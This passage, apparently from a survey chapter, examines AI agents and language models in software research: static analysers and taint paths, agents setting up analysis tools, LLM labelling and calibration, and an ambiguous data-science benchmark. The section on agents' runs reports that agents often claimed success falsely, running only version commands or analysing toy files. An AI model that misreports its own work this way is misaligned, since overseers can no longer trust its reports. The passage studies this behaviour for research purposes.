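Many analysers start by building a data-flow graph. Its nodes are the program's expressions and statements, and an edge joins two nodes if a value can pass from one to the other. To look for a security hole, the analyser needs a list of sources, where untrusted data can enter the program, and a list of sinks, where such data could do damage. It may also have a list of sanitisers, which make the data safe. It then searches the graph for paths

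v₁ → v₂ → … → vₖ

where v₁ is a source, vₖ is a sink and no node on the path is a sanitiser. Each such path produces an alarm.

Li, Dutta and Naik (2025), in *IRIS*, give an example from cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules:

1. A user supplies a text to the function `isValid`. This is the source.
2. `isValid` passes the text to `parse`.
3. If `parse` fails, the program puts the user's text into an error message.
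4. The message goes to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, which treats it as an expression to evaluate. This is the sink.

An attacker could therefore enter a command that deletes files on the server.

To find a memory leak, such as the one in the constructed `classify` function, the analyser starts where the code allocates memory and checks whether every path out of the function frees it. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, has a similar rule for locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.

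### Why analysers raise false alarms

An analyser usually can't tell which paths a program will take in practice, so it assumes that many of them are possible. It also knows little about who uses the program and where. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, reviewed 500 of CodeQL's false alarms in Java projects and found these causes:

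| What CodeQL missed | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A check or limit on the data | 36.6% | A name from a web request reaches a command that deletes folders, but the program first checks it against a list of registered datasets |
| The code is not exposed to attackers | 29.4% | An offline evaluation tool builds a database command out of text |
| Who controls the data or sees the output | 27.6% | A request determines a file path, but only administrators can make that request |
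| The code releases a lock | 5.0% | The release is in a `finally` block, which runs even after an error |
| The destination is harmless | 1.4% | Data goes to an internal stream and never to a web page |

In the administrator example, CodeQL traced the data correctly. The alarm was false only because the people who could exploit the path already had permission to change the files. More precise tracing wouldn't prevent this false alarm, but a model that can read the surrounding code might detect it.

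These shares describe the sample better than they describe CodeQL's output, because the sample gives ten rules equal weight. Sajadi and colleagues took 50 alarms from each of the ten rules that produced the most false alarms, even though one of them, about user input reaching log files, produced 60% of the ten rules' false alarms.

### Why analysers miss faults

CodeQL missed the vulnerability in cron-utils because it lacked the specifications needed, even though it lists sources and sinks for more than 360 Java library modules. Complete lists would still not let a static analyser catch every problem. On the slow webcam page, for example, a rule about missing `dispose()` calls would not detect a slowdown caused by the library's growing store of shaders.

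How much CodeQL misses depends on how it is set up. Li, Dutta and Naik found that it detected 27 of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, including 22 of 55 that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Sajadi and colleagues used a later version of CodeQL and a larger edition of the same benchmark, and their rule for this type of vulnerability detected only 5 of 52. The two teams used different sets of rules, which may explain much of the gap. To judge how strongly a lack of warnings suggests that code is safe, a researcher therefore has to measure the detection rate of the exact configuration in use.

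### Can an agent get the tools running?

An agent first has to install the analyser and run it on the right code. Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, tested this with seven tools, of which four are static analysers:

| Tool | Language | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Clang Static Analyzer | C/C++ | Warns about likely bugs in the source code |
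| cflow | C | Lists which functions call which |
| Infer | Java | Reports problems such as unreleased resources and unsafe use of threads |
| WALA | Java | Builds call graphs and works out which objects a variable can refer to |
| KLEE | C/C++ | Explores paths by treating inputs as unknowns, and generates tests |
| AFL++ | C/C++ | Runs the program on many altered inputs to find crashes |
| SJK | Java | Records how a running program uses memory and processor time |

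They paired each C/C++ tool with the projects curl, ImageMagick, fastfetch, masscan and radare2, and each Java tool with Tika, Closure, Saxon-HE, JMH and Checkstyle. This gave 35 tasks. The agent had to create an isolated environment, install the tool, build the project if necessary and run the analysis, within 120 steps, five hours and $2.

To succeed, the agent had to leave a set-up that worked again when a researcher re-ran it, and output that referred to the project's own code, such as warnings that named its files. Finishing without an error was not enough. The researcher compared the agent's output with the results of a set-up prepared by hand. The test did not score whether the agent had chosen good settings for the tool.

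Bouzenia and colleagues compared AnalysisAgent, which they designed for this task, with three other agents. RAG-Agent reads instructions on the web and writes complete scripts. Mini-SWE-agent is the general-purpose shell agent from the retrieval experiments, and ExecutionAgent was made for building projects and running their tests. In the table, the first number is the share of tasks on which the agent claimed success, averaged over three runs. The second is the share that passed the manual check, which covered one run.

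| Agent | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | Average verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 73% / 9% | 98% / 6% | 49% / 3% | 93% / 23% | 10% |
| Mini-SWE-agent | 100% / 9% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 57% | 87% / 63% | 37% |
| ExecutionAgent | 30% / 40% | 63% / 54% | 50% / 57% | 86% / 77% | 57% |
| AnalysisAgent | 77% / 54% | 97% / 75% | 94% / 91% | 97% / 94% | 79% |

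The best combination of agent and model completed 33 of the 35 tasks. AnalysisAgent's lead may be smaller on new tools and projects, because Bouzenia and colleagues designed it in response to the other agents' failures on tasks from this benchmark. All four models were cheap, and the harness might matter less with stronger models.

### Runs that analysed nothing useful

With three of the four models, mini-SWE-agent claimed success on every task. That makes 105 claims in the checked runs, and 75 of them were false. (The paper's abstract states that agents' claims consistently overstate their success, but ExecutionAgent's claimed rate was lower than its verified rate with two models. Its claims varied widely between runs, and the manual check covered only one.)

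Some agents installed the tool, ran a command that printed its version number or help text, and stopped. Others analysed a small example file instead of the project, or built the project and then skipped or misconfigured the analysis. A fault study could easily record such a run as "no problems found". An empty report is also a normal result of a proper analysis. In the runs that AnalysisAgent marked as successful, the Clang Static Analyzer reported a median of zero bugs. To tell a failed analysis from a proper one that found nothing, someone has to check the log for signs that the tool processed the project's files.

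An analysis can run correctly and still test very little of a program. AFL++ typically covered only 0.44% of a program's code, because the agents were told to spend at most three minutes on the final analysis. Finding no crashes in such a run is almost no evidence that the program is free of bugs.

Agents also sometimes failed to recognise that they had succeeded. Mini-SWE-agent obtained three correct warnings about curl but never recognised this as success, because an outdated status message led it to conclude that the environment had failed.

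Bouzenia and colleagues traced the causes of 182 failed runs that had complete logs. Some runs had more than one cause. In 73, the agent used the analysis tool wrongly or couldn't produce the input it needed. In 67, it got stuck on installing the tool or building the project. In 42, the model wrote tool calls that the harness couldn't read. 34 runs ran out of steps or time, and 21 ended with an incorrect result. Wrong results were probably more common than this suggests, since the 182 runs are only about 60% of all failures.

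Java accounted for 62% of failures but 43% of tasks. Infer and WALA work on compiled Java code, so the agent had to build the whole project before it could analyse anything. Some static analysers, like debuggers, may therefore be unusable on an old project that no longer builds. Of the 213 vulnerable Java versions in Sajadi and colleagues' benchmark, 167 built and produced a CodeQL report.

AnalysisAgent divides the work into four stages: create the environment, install the tool, prepare the project and run the analysis. Its harness shortens long logs to their beginning, their end and any lines that match any of about 70 common error patterns. When the agent claims to have finished, a separate model call reviews the commands and output files and can send the agent back to work. In single runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, the full agent passed the manual check on 89% of tasks. It passed on 69% without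 the final review, 60% without the stages and 51% with unshortened logs, where the model had to find the error messages itself.

### Combining a model with an analyser

Li, Dutta and Naik address both weaknesses of analysers by giving a model the parts of the job that require knowledge of libraries and context. Their system, IRIS, looks for one class of vulnerability at a time:

1. CodeQL lists the library functions that a project calls and the project's own public functions.
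2. A language model labels those that could be sources or sinks for this class of vulnerability.
3. CodeQL uses the labels to search the whole project for paths from a source to a sink.
4. The model reads the code along each path, explains whether the path is dangerous, and then accepts or rejects it.

In cron-utils, the model correctly labelled the source and the sink that CodeQL had missed. CodeQL then found eight paths, and the model rejected five. The remaining three included the real vulnerability.

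On the 120 known vulnerabilities, IRIS with GPT-4 detected 55, compared with 27 for CodeQL alone. It reached 55 only when GPT-4 labelled both ends of the path, the sources and the sinks. It detected 36 with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and only 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks.

The average share of false alarms in a project fell from 90.0% to 84.8%. This measure counts an alarm as false unless its path goes through code that developers changed to fix the known vulnerability, so it can also count alarms about real but unknown vulnerabilities as false. When Li, Dutta and Naik examined 50 alarms by hand, 27 showed a possible way to attack the program, which would put the share of false alarms at 46%. The true share could be higher because some of those attacks might not work.

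These results come from GPT-4, which is long out of date. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better score with Claude Sonnet 4. Its agent writes a new CodeQL query for each vulnerability, tests it on the project before and after the fix, and revises it up to ten times. The queries detected 80.0% of 130 vulnerabilities, compared with 35.4% for IRIS and 20.0% for CodeQL's standard queries. The average F1 score was 0.70 for QLCoder, 0.05 for IRIS and 0.07 for the standard queries.

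However, QLCoder had an easier task than IRIS, because it received a description of each vulnerability and the developers' fix, while IRIS had to find the vulnerability from its class alone. QLCoder is still useful for a fault study, which often starts from faults with known fixes. Once an agent has turned one fault into a query, it can search other projects for the same pattern. Wang and colleagues found two previously unknown bugs this way. Each query took about an hour to write and cost $2.90.

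### Who should dismiss an alarm

In IRIS, the model makes the final decision on every alarm. Rejecting an alarm is riskier than accepting one because it requires ruling out every execution that could trigger the error, whereas a single such execution is enough to confirm a bug.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in an Android audio driver that earlier model-based filtering and human reviewers had both dismissed. The code uses a 64-bit number to limit a loop over a 16-item array. It first rejects any value above 16, which makes the loop look safe, but it allows negative values. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check, becomes 17 when the program shortens it to 32 bits, and makes the loop run past the end of the array.

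The Evident system dismisses an alarm only if a precise analyser, Frama-C/Eva, rules out the error. The model can't dismiss alarms itself. It writes a small C program that sets up the conditions for running the suspicious code. Automatic checks reject the program if it restricts the inputs or skips part of the reported path, and Frama-C/Eva analyses the program if it passes.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested Evident on 200 alarms, including 40 confirmed bugs. Depending on the model, it dismissed 49% to 64% of the false alarms and none of the bugs. Systems in which GPT-5.5 made the decision dismissed more false alarms and were more accurate overall, but they also dismissed 11 to 18 of the bugs. With a sample of only 40 bugs, Evident could still dismiss up to about 7% of real bugs in general, and 39 of the 40 came from a single detector.

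Overall scores such as accuracy and F1 can hide how many real bugs a filter discards. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industry study, found that the best model-based filter was 93% to 94% accurate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) discusses a filter called ZeroFalse that reached an F1 score of 0.91 on 1,449 real warnings and 525 false ones. Keeping every warning would have scored about 0.85.

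### What a flag is worth

Suppose an agent is investigating the slow webcam page and puts the probability of a memory leak at 0.4 before it runs an analyser. The analyser flags 80% of pages with a real leak and 20% of pages whose slowdown has another cause. (All of these numbers are invented.) Out of 100 such pages, 40 would have a leak, and the analyser would flag 32 of them. It would also flag 12 of the other 60. After a flag, the probability of a leak is

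P(leak | flag) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

and if the analyser stays silent, it is

P(leak | silence) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14

The result is useful either way, but it doesn't establish the cause. An agent that recorded a leak for every flagged page would be wrong about 12 of the 44 and would miss 8 leaks among the 56 unflagged pages.

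A flag from the same analyser is much weaker evidence when leaks are rare, and even a good analyser can then produce mostly false alarms. If only 2% of the functions in a large project leak, a flag raises the probability of a leak to just 0.08, so more than nine alarms in ten are false.

The calculation also assumes that the analyser really examined the page. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent misconfigured it and it processed nothing, in which case it is always silent. Silence then has a probability of 0.6 if there is a leak and 0.9 if there isn't, and it lowers the probability of a leak only to

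(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.78 ≈ 0.31

instead of 0.14. Checking the log is therefore worth the trouble before anyone treats an empty report as good news.

In a real study, the rates of 80% and 20% would be unknown at first. A researcher can estimate them by running the analyser on cases with a known cause. But if it flags 32 of 40 known leaks, its true detection rate could still be from about 65% to 90%. If it flagged half of the other cases instead of a fifth, a flag would raise the probability of a leak only to 0.52. A second analyser with the same list of functions would add little, because it would tend to make the same mistakes. A different kind of evidence, such as a count of tensors in the running page, would help more.

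### Models accept reassurance too easily

Language models don't necessarily weigh an analyser's output in this way. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations judge whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and varied the analyser notes supplied with the code. Some notes were true, while others falsely claimed that a safety check existed or was missing. For example, one note described line 12 as checking a value, but the line contained only `return -1;`.

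True notes barely improved accuracy. False alarms never lowered it significantly, and sometimes raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances were more harmful. In five of the eleven configurations, they significantly reduced the share of vulnerable functions detected, by 11 to 19 percentage points. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

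When the same model had to check each false claim separately, it refuted 76% of those in false assurances and 79% of those in false alarms. Liu and Gao therefore added a separate model call that compared every note with the code and listed the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. Instructions within the original prompt were less reliable. The best one raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions used to select it, but by only 8 points on new ones, where the gain was not statistically significant.

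## Deciding which cases a human should label

Some cases will remain doubtful even when an agent has code, a debugger and an analyser, and Yu and colleagues want the agent to recognise these and ask a person. Härtel's agents almost never answered "unclear", so a researcher can't rely on a model to flag doubtful cases. The researcher can instead check the model's confidence in each label, or whether several models choose the same label.

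### Ten labelling tasks

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, tested both signals. They gave six models ten labelling tasks that people had already done in five earlier studies, with much the same instructions and a few worked examples. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels:

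α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The table shows the mean alpha for pairs of annotators, using the three best models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

| Task | Two people | Person and model | Two models | Human work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a summary of some code accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Does it contain everything important? | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 33% |
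| Does it contain only what is necessary? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 33% |
| Is it similar to another summary? | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 16.5% |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 9% |
| Does a requirement state a cause and an effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 30% |
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 33% |
| Do they perform the same operations? | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 33% |
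| Do they have the same effects? | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Did a code change resolve an analyser's warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 25% |

On seven of the ten tasks, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. They did worst on the analyser's warnings, where the two human annotators mostly agreed.

For the last column, Ahmed and colleagues replaced one human rating per item with GPT-4's, starting with the items on which GPT-4 was most confident. They counted how many ratings they could replace before the overall agreement changed significantly. A saving of 33% therefore means that GPT-4 supplied one of the three ratings for every item, and people supplied the other two.

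This is a lenient test. Eleven people rated each of only 40 variable names, so replacing one rater could hardly change the result. Unchanged agreement also doesn't show that the labels are right. Ahmed and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with those of the majority of human raters. Except on the tasks about pairs of functions, GPT-4 made some mistakes even among the 10% of answers it was most confident in. They concluded that models could not yet replace all the people who label an item.

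### What agreement among models predicts

Ahmed and colleagues suggest first running several models on the whole dataset and measuring how well they agree with each other. If the models' alpha is above 0.5, a model can replace one human rating per item. If alpha is lower, a model should replace a rating only on items where the model is highly confident. They base this rule on the ten tasks, across which models' agreement with each other had a correlation of 0.65 with their agreement with people.

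The correlation only weakly supports the rule. It rests on ten tasks, four of which use the same code summaries and three the same pairs of functions. It also depends heavily on the two tasks on which the models disagreed most. Among the eight tasks that pass the threshold, the correlation is only about 0.42. Low agreement among models is therefore a useful warning, but high agreement doesn't show that a task is safe to automate. For example, when judging whether a summary contains only what is necessary, models agreed with each other at 0.74 but with people at 0.21.

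*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar gap with three models that diagnosed students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring dialogues. The models' alpha with one another was 0.77, well above the threshold, but their kappa with the human reference labels was only 0.52 to 0.60.

Other results are more favourable to LLM labelling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 studies with LLMs. In the seven studies where people agreed with each other most, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and alpha between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all but the oldest model. In the other seven, alpha was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between models and people.

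For software, newer models still do worse than a human annotator. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on rating code summaries, commit messages and code readability. They compared each model's ratings with the median human rating and, as a human baseline, each person's ratings with the median of the other people's. Over all items, every model scored below the human baseline on every criterion. On whether a summary of Java code covers its content, the models' alpha was 0.49 to 0.59 and the human baseline was 0.84.

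The fact that a model appears to outperform people on the items they dispute is no reason to let it decide those items. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while people's agreement with each other was close to zero. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place, that person gained a lead of similar size. The lead came from selecting items on which the other raters had disagreed.

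### Selective labelling

Agreement across a dataset helps a researcher decide whether to use a model at all. To choose which items people should label, the researcher needs a score for each item, such as the model's confidence. In selective labelling, the system keeps the model's label if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the item to a person. The share of items the system labels automatically is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate among the automatic labels.

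Suppose a model assigns root causes to the 684 issues in Quan and colleagues' study, and the system keeps only the 40% of labels with the highest confidence. If 85% of these are right, the system keeps about 274 labels, 41 of them wrong, and leaves 410 issues for people to label. The table compares this with other thresholds. The accuracies are invented, except for the overall figure of 49%, which matches the best model in *AutoEmpirical*.

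| Coverage | Accuracy of automatic labels | Automatic labels | Wrong | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 137 | 10 | 547 |
| 40% | 85% | 274 | 41 | 410 |
| 60% | 70% | 410 | 123 | 274 |
| 100% | 49% | 684 | 349 | 0 |

Raising coverage from 40% to 60% means people label 136 fewer issues, but it adds 82 errors. At 40% coverage, the dataset is 94% accurate if people label their share perfectly.

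That may still not be good enough, depending on where the errors fall. Quan and colleagues attributed 163 faults to Incorrect Code Logic. If the model wrongly gave that label to all 41 issues, the count would rise by a quarter, to 204. This example also goes further than Ahmed and colleagues recommend, because nobody looks at the 274 issues.

*HyPAC* (2026) describes a way to choose the threshold. People first label a calibration set, and the method uses those labels to estimate the error at each possible threshold. It then automates as many items as it can while keeping the estimated error below a limit the researcher sets. The limit is only reliable if the calibration set resembles the rest of the data. A threshold chosen on issues from TensorFlow.js itself might be too low for issues from small third-party libraries.

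### Whether the confidence score means anything

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the items to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. If the 274 automatic labels had an average confidence of 0.95, a researcher who trusted that number would expect 14 errors instead of 41. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts items into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

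ECE = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here n is the number of items and nᵦ is the number in group b.

Ahmed and colleagues measured GPT-4's confidence by the probability it gave its answer. Researchers often can't do this with current models. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, got no usable probabilities from the services running their 19 language models, so they had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The models labelled 7,977 items in 18 tasks, such as identifying emotions or political views. The table shows median results for some of the models on 15 of these tasks, with a confidence threshold of 0.9.

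| Model | ECE | Coverage | Accuracy of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

At the same threshold, about 5% of the accepted labels are wrong with Fable 5.1 and 36% with Luna. A researcher therefore can't assume that 90% of the labels above a threshold of 0.9 will be right.

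A poorly calibrated model's confidence can still be useful. Averaged over all levels of coverage, Gemini 3.8 Flash was about as accurate as Fable 5.1 (0.795 and 0.796), although its ECE was more than twice as high. This suggests that Gemini's confidence scores rank its answers well enough for selective labelling, but that it needs a stricter threshold. Finding that threshold requires human labels.

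A confidence threshold helps only if the model is more accurate when it is more confident. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns only a choice and its probabilities. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items but right on only 38% of those, about the base rate. On figurative language, 97.5% of its confident labels were right. People therefore need to check the confidence score separately for each kind of label, because a model whose confidence is a good guide to symptoms may be overconfident about root causes.

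Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tried to correct confidence scores after the model had produced them. Some standard methods reduced the calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but often by moving nearly all scores close to the model's average accuracy. A model that is right on 49% of issues and reports a confidence of 0.49 for every one is perfectly calibrated, but a researcher can't use its scores to choose which issues to check.

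They also show what can happen when a researcher discards the items the model is unsure about. GPT-5-nano rated about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US central bank by whether they favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The researchers then estimated how strongly the ratings were related to changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of the model's labels, and 0.026 with only its most confident ones. Filtering by confidence therefore moved the result further from the human one, though some of that drop may come from losing sentences rather than from wrong labels, because the researchers did not recalculate the human result on the same reduced set.

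### When models share an error

Selecting cases by model confidence or agreement can miss a mistake that all the models make. If every model confidently labels a missing `dispose()` as Incorrect Code Logic when it counts as API Misuse under the study's rules, none of these issues will go to a person for labeling.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. Nine models from seven developers judged the relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other, in 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the nine models were worth:

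n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. A researcher who asked people to label only the pairs on which the models disagreed would have missed those 29 errors.

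These models are no longer current, but better ones may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. A second model may therefore catch very few of the errors in the first one's confident labels.

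People can find shared errors by also checking a random sample of the confident labels. If they check 100 of the 274 automatic labels and find 15 wrong, the error rate for all 274 is probably between 10% and 21%. If the errors have something in common, such as the treatment of `dispose()`, people can then correct every label of that kind.

### When there is no single correct label

Error rates and thresholds depend on each item having a correct label. Suppose a researcher interviews developers about a memory leak that nobody fixed for years, and one says, "That part of the code was never really ours." One analyst might read this as a remark about how the company divides up work, and another as an attempt to avoid blame. In some kinds of qualitative research, both readings can be valuable, and the difference between them is a finding.

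*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) discusses an open letter from 419 qualitative researchers who reject generative AI for methods such as reflexive thematic analysis. In these methods, researchers develop themes from the material while examining how their own position shapes their reading. The signatories argue that this requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". If that is right, selective labelling makes no sense for these methods, because there is no accuracy to estimate and a researcher who saw only the low-confidence passages would miss most of the analysis.

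The guidelines, written by 22 researchers, allow models in qualitative work but require anyone who replaces people with a model to explain whether and how this is justified. They recommend supporting the case with agreement among models, for example an alpha above 0.8, and checking a sample against human experts because models can share biases. For interpretive material such as interviews, agreement can't show that a model is suitable, according to the guidelines, which call for a methodological justification. They therefore support much of the objection but leave the decision to the researchers on each study.

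Baltes and colleagues also criticise Ahmed and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 as far too low, although the two papers share an author, Christoph Treude. They cite Krippendorff's advice to discard data with an alpha below 0.667 and draw only tentative conclusions from data below 0.8. By that standard, the human labels for six of Ahmed and colleagues' ten tasks should be discarded too.

When agreement is low, the guidelines recommend that experts label in rounds, discuss their differences and write down rules until alpha reaches 0.8. This suits root causes, because a study can decide by convention whether a missing `dispose()` counts as API misuse. It suits quality ratings less well, because He et al. argue that something like the conciseness of a summary may have no single correct rating. In that case, a rule that produces agreement could hide a real difference between readers.

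Disagreement can be worth reporting in a fault study too, because the guidelines allowed more than one answer for 40 of the 100 disputed labels that Härtel examined. To report it, researchers have to keep each annotator's label, but Ahmed and colleagues had difficulty finding datasets that did this because many keep only the final label the annotators agreed on.

Separate labels can also make confidence scores more informative. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found that scores adjusted to fit majority votes misrepresent how annotators divide. Using one randomly chosen annotator's label for each calibration item worked almost as well as using all the labels. If scores were adjusted to fit individual labels, a confidence of 0.6 in API Misuse would mean that about six in ten annotators would choose that label, and the study could report the split.

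## Data-science tasks that can be read in two ways

When a data-science task can be read in two ways, the agent's choice of reading affects every number it reports, whereas a doubtful bug report affects only one label in a study. The finished analysis may still look normal. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, tested whether agents notice the ambiguity before they start work. They took tasks with clear instructions and made a second version of each that leaves unclear what to predict or how the predictions will be scored.

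### How the pairs are made

The tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. An agent typically gets a table of training data, builds a model that predicts one column (the target) from the others, and submits predictions for a test table that lacks that column. A metric, such as the average error, then scores the predictions.

In 51 pairs, the second version hides the target. Stoisser and colleagues give the columns meaningless names and add a decoy, an invented column that could just as well be the target. They make it as follows:

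1. They pick columns that are only weakly related to the true target and combine them into one score per row.
2. They sort the rows by this score and hand out the true target's values in order, with the smallest value going to the row with the lowest score.
3. They add noise, aiming for a decoy that a standard model can predict about as well as the true target.

The decoy column contains the same values as the target column, in a different order. The two columns are randomly named `val_1` and `val_2`, and Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the prompt so that it doesn't reveal which one to predict.

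In the other 61 pairs, the second version omits the metric, and only the prompt changes. In one task, the agent must detect cacti in aerial photographs. The original prompt specifies the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random picture with a cactus gets a higher score than a random picture without one. The ambiguous prompt mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". An agent that expects AUC should submit probabilities, but one that expects accuracy might submit yes-or-no answers, which rank the pictures much more crudely.

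If C(o) is the set of readings that fit the prompt and data o, the agent should ideally ask for clarification when |C(o)| > 1 and otherwise do the task. Both versions of a task are scored the same way, so a lower score on the ambiguous version reflects the missing information.

### One pair in full

This pair is about forecasting how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour:

| | Original | Ambiguous version |
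|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Predict `count`, the total number of rentals | Predict the "value" |
| Training data | `datetime`, `season`, `holiday`, `workingday`, `weather`, `temp`, `atemp`, `humidity`, `windspeed`, `casual`, `registered`, `count` | `datetime`, `f_01` to `f_08`, `val_1`, `val_2` |
| Test data | `datetime` and the eight columns from `season` to `windspeed` | `datetime`, `f_01` to `f_08` |
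| Submission | `datetime`, `count` | `datetime`, `prediction` |
| Scored against | The true `count` | The true `count`, which is `val_1` in the training data |

Gemini 3 Flash guessed that the two columns were rentals by casual and by registered users, so it predicted their sum. The guess makes sense to anyone who remembers the original data, but casual and registered rentals are very unlikely to consist of exactly the same numbers, as these columns do. Since both columns have the same average, the sum is on average twice the true count. The agent's score fell from 0.937 on the original data to 0.692. When it could ask which column to predict, it scored 0.937 again.

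### Whether the ambiguity is real

A language model and a human reviewer checked each candidate pair. They asked whether at least two readings were reasonable, whether they were still reasonable given the data, whether the choice between them mattered, and whether the rest of the task was intact. Of 149 candidates, 112 passed. When three models repeated the check, they agreed with the final decision to keep or reject a pair in 80% to 85% of cases. This supports the decisions less than it seems to, because accepting all 149 candidates would have given 75% agreement.

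Stoisser and colleagues ran a better check by trying to identify the true target column with six methods, including statistical comparisons and strong language models. These methods picked the right column in 49% to 63% of tasks. Always choosing `val_1` would have been right in 61%, so the methods found little or no evidence of which column was the target.

The decoys vary in quality. In the worst mismatch in the set, a standard model explains 34% of the variation in the true bicycle count but 64% of the variation in its decoy, so an agent that preferred the more predictable column would have chosen the wrong one.

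The ambiguity is also easier to spot than in most real work. Two unnamed columns with identical values stand out, while a real table might contain `revenue` and `net_revenue` with no sign that the client cares about the difference.

### A simulated client

Each agent worked on the original task, the ambiguous version, and the ambiguous version with a chance to ask one question. In the third case, the agent could look at the data but not build models before it wrote either a question of up to 50 words or "NONE". Claude Haiku 4.6, which had the missing information, answered any question.

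The answers are truthful but narrow. If the agent asks how to split the data, it learns nothing about the target, and if it asks for modelling advice, it is refused. A real client might be vague or unavailable, but might also volunteer the missing fact or answer a second question. Using GPT-5.4 to answer Claude Haiku 4.5's questions barely changed the results.

### What the ambiguity costs

All five agents used OpenCode, an open-source harness for programming agents. The table shows their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the original task, on the ambiguous version, and on the ambiguous version with one question allowed.

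| Model | Hidden target | Hidden metric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 / 0.44 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.22 / 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 / 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 / 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.23 / 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.27 / 0.23 / 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 / 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.26 / 0.22 / 0.26 |

When the target was hidden, agents that could ask for clarification recovered about 60% to 90% of the lost performance. Hiding the metric caused a smaller loss, and the agents recovered nearly all of it. Using a stronger model did not prevent the loss, since GPT-5.4 lost more than any other model when the target was hidden.

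Most of that loss came from predicting the wrong target. Without a clarifying question, the agents did this in 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63% (GPT-5.4) of tasks. GPT-5.4 predicted the intended target in only 27%, which is worse than choosing between the two columns at random. This may be because it often combined the columns, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the bicycles, which is wrong whichever column was intended.

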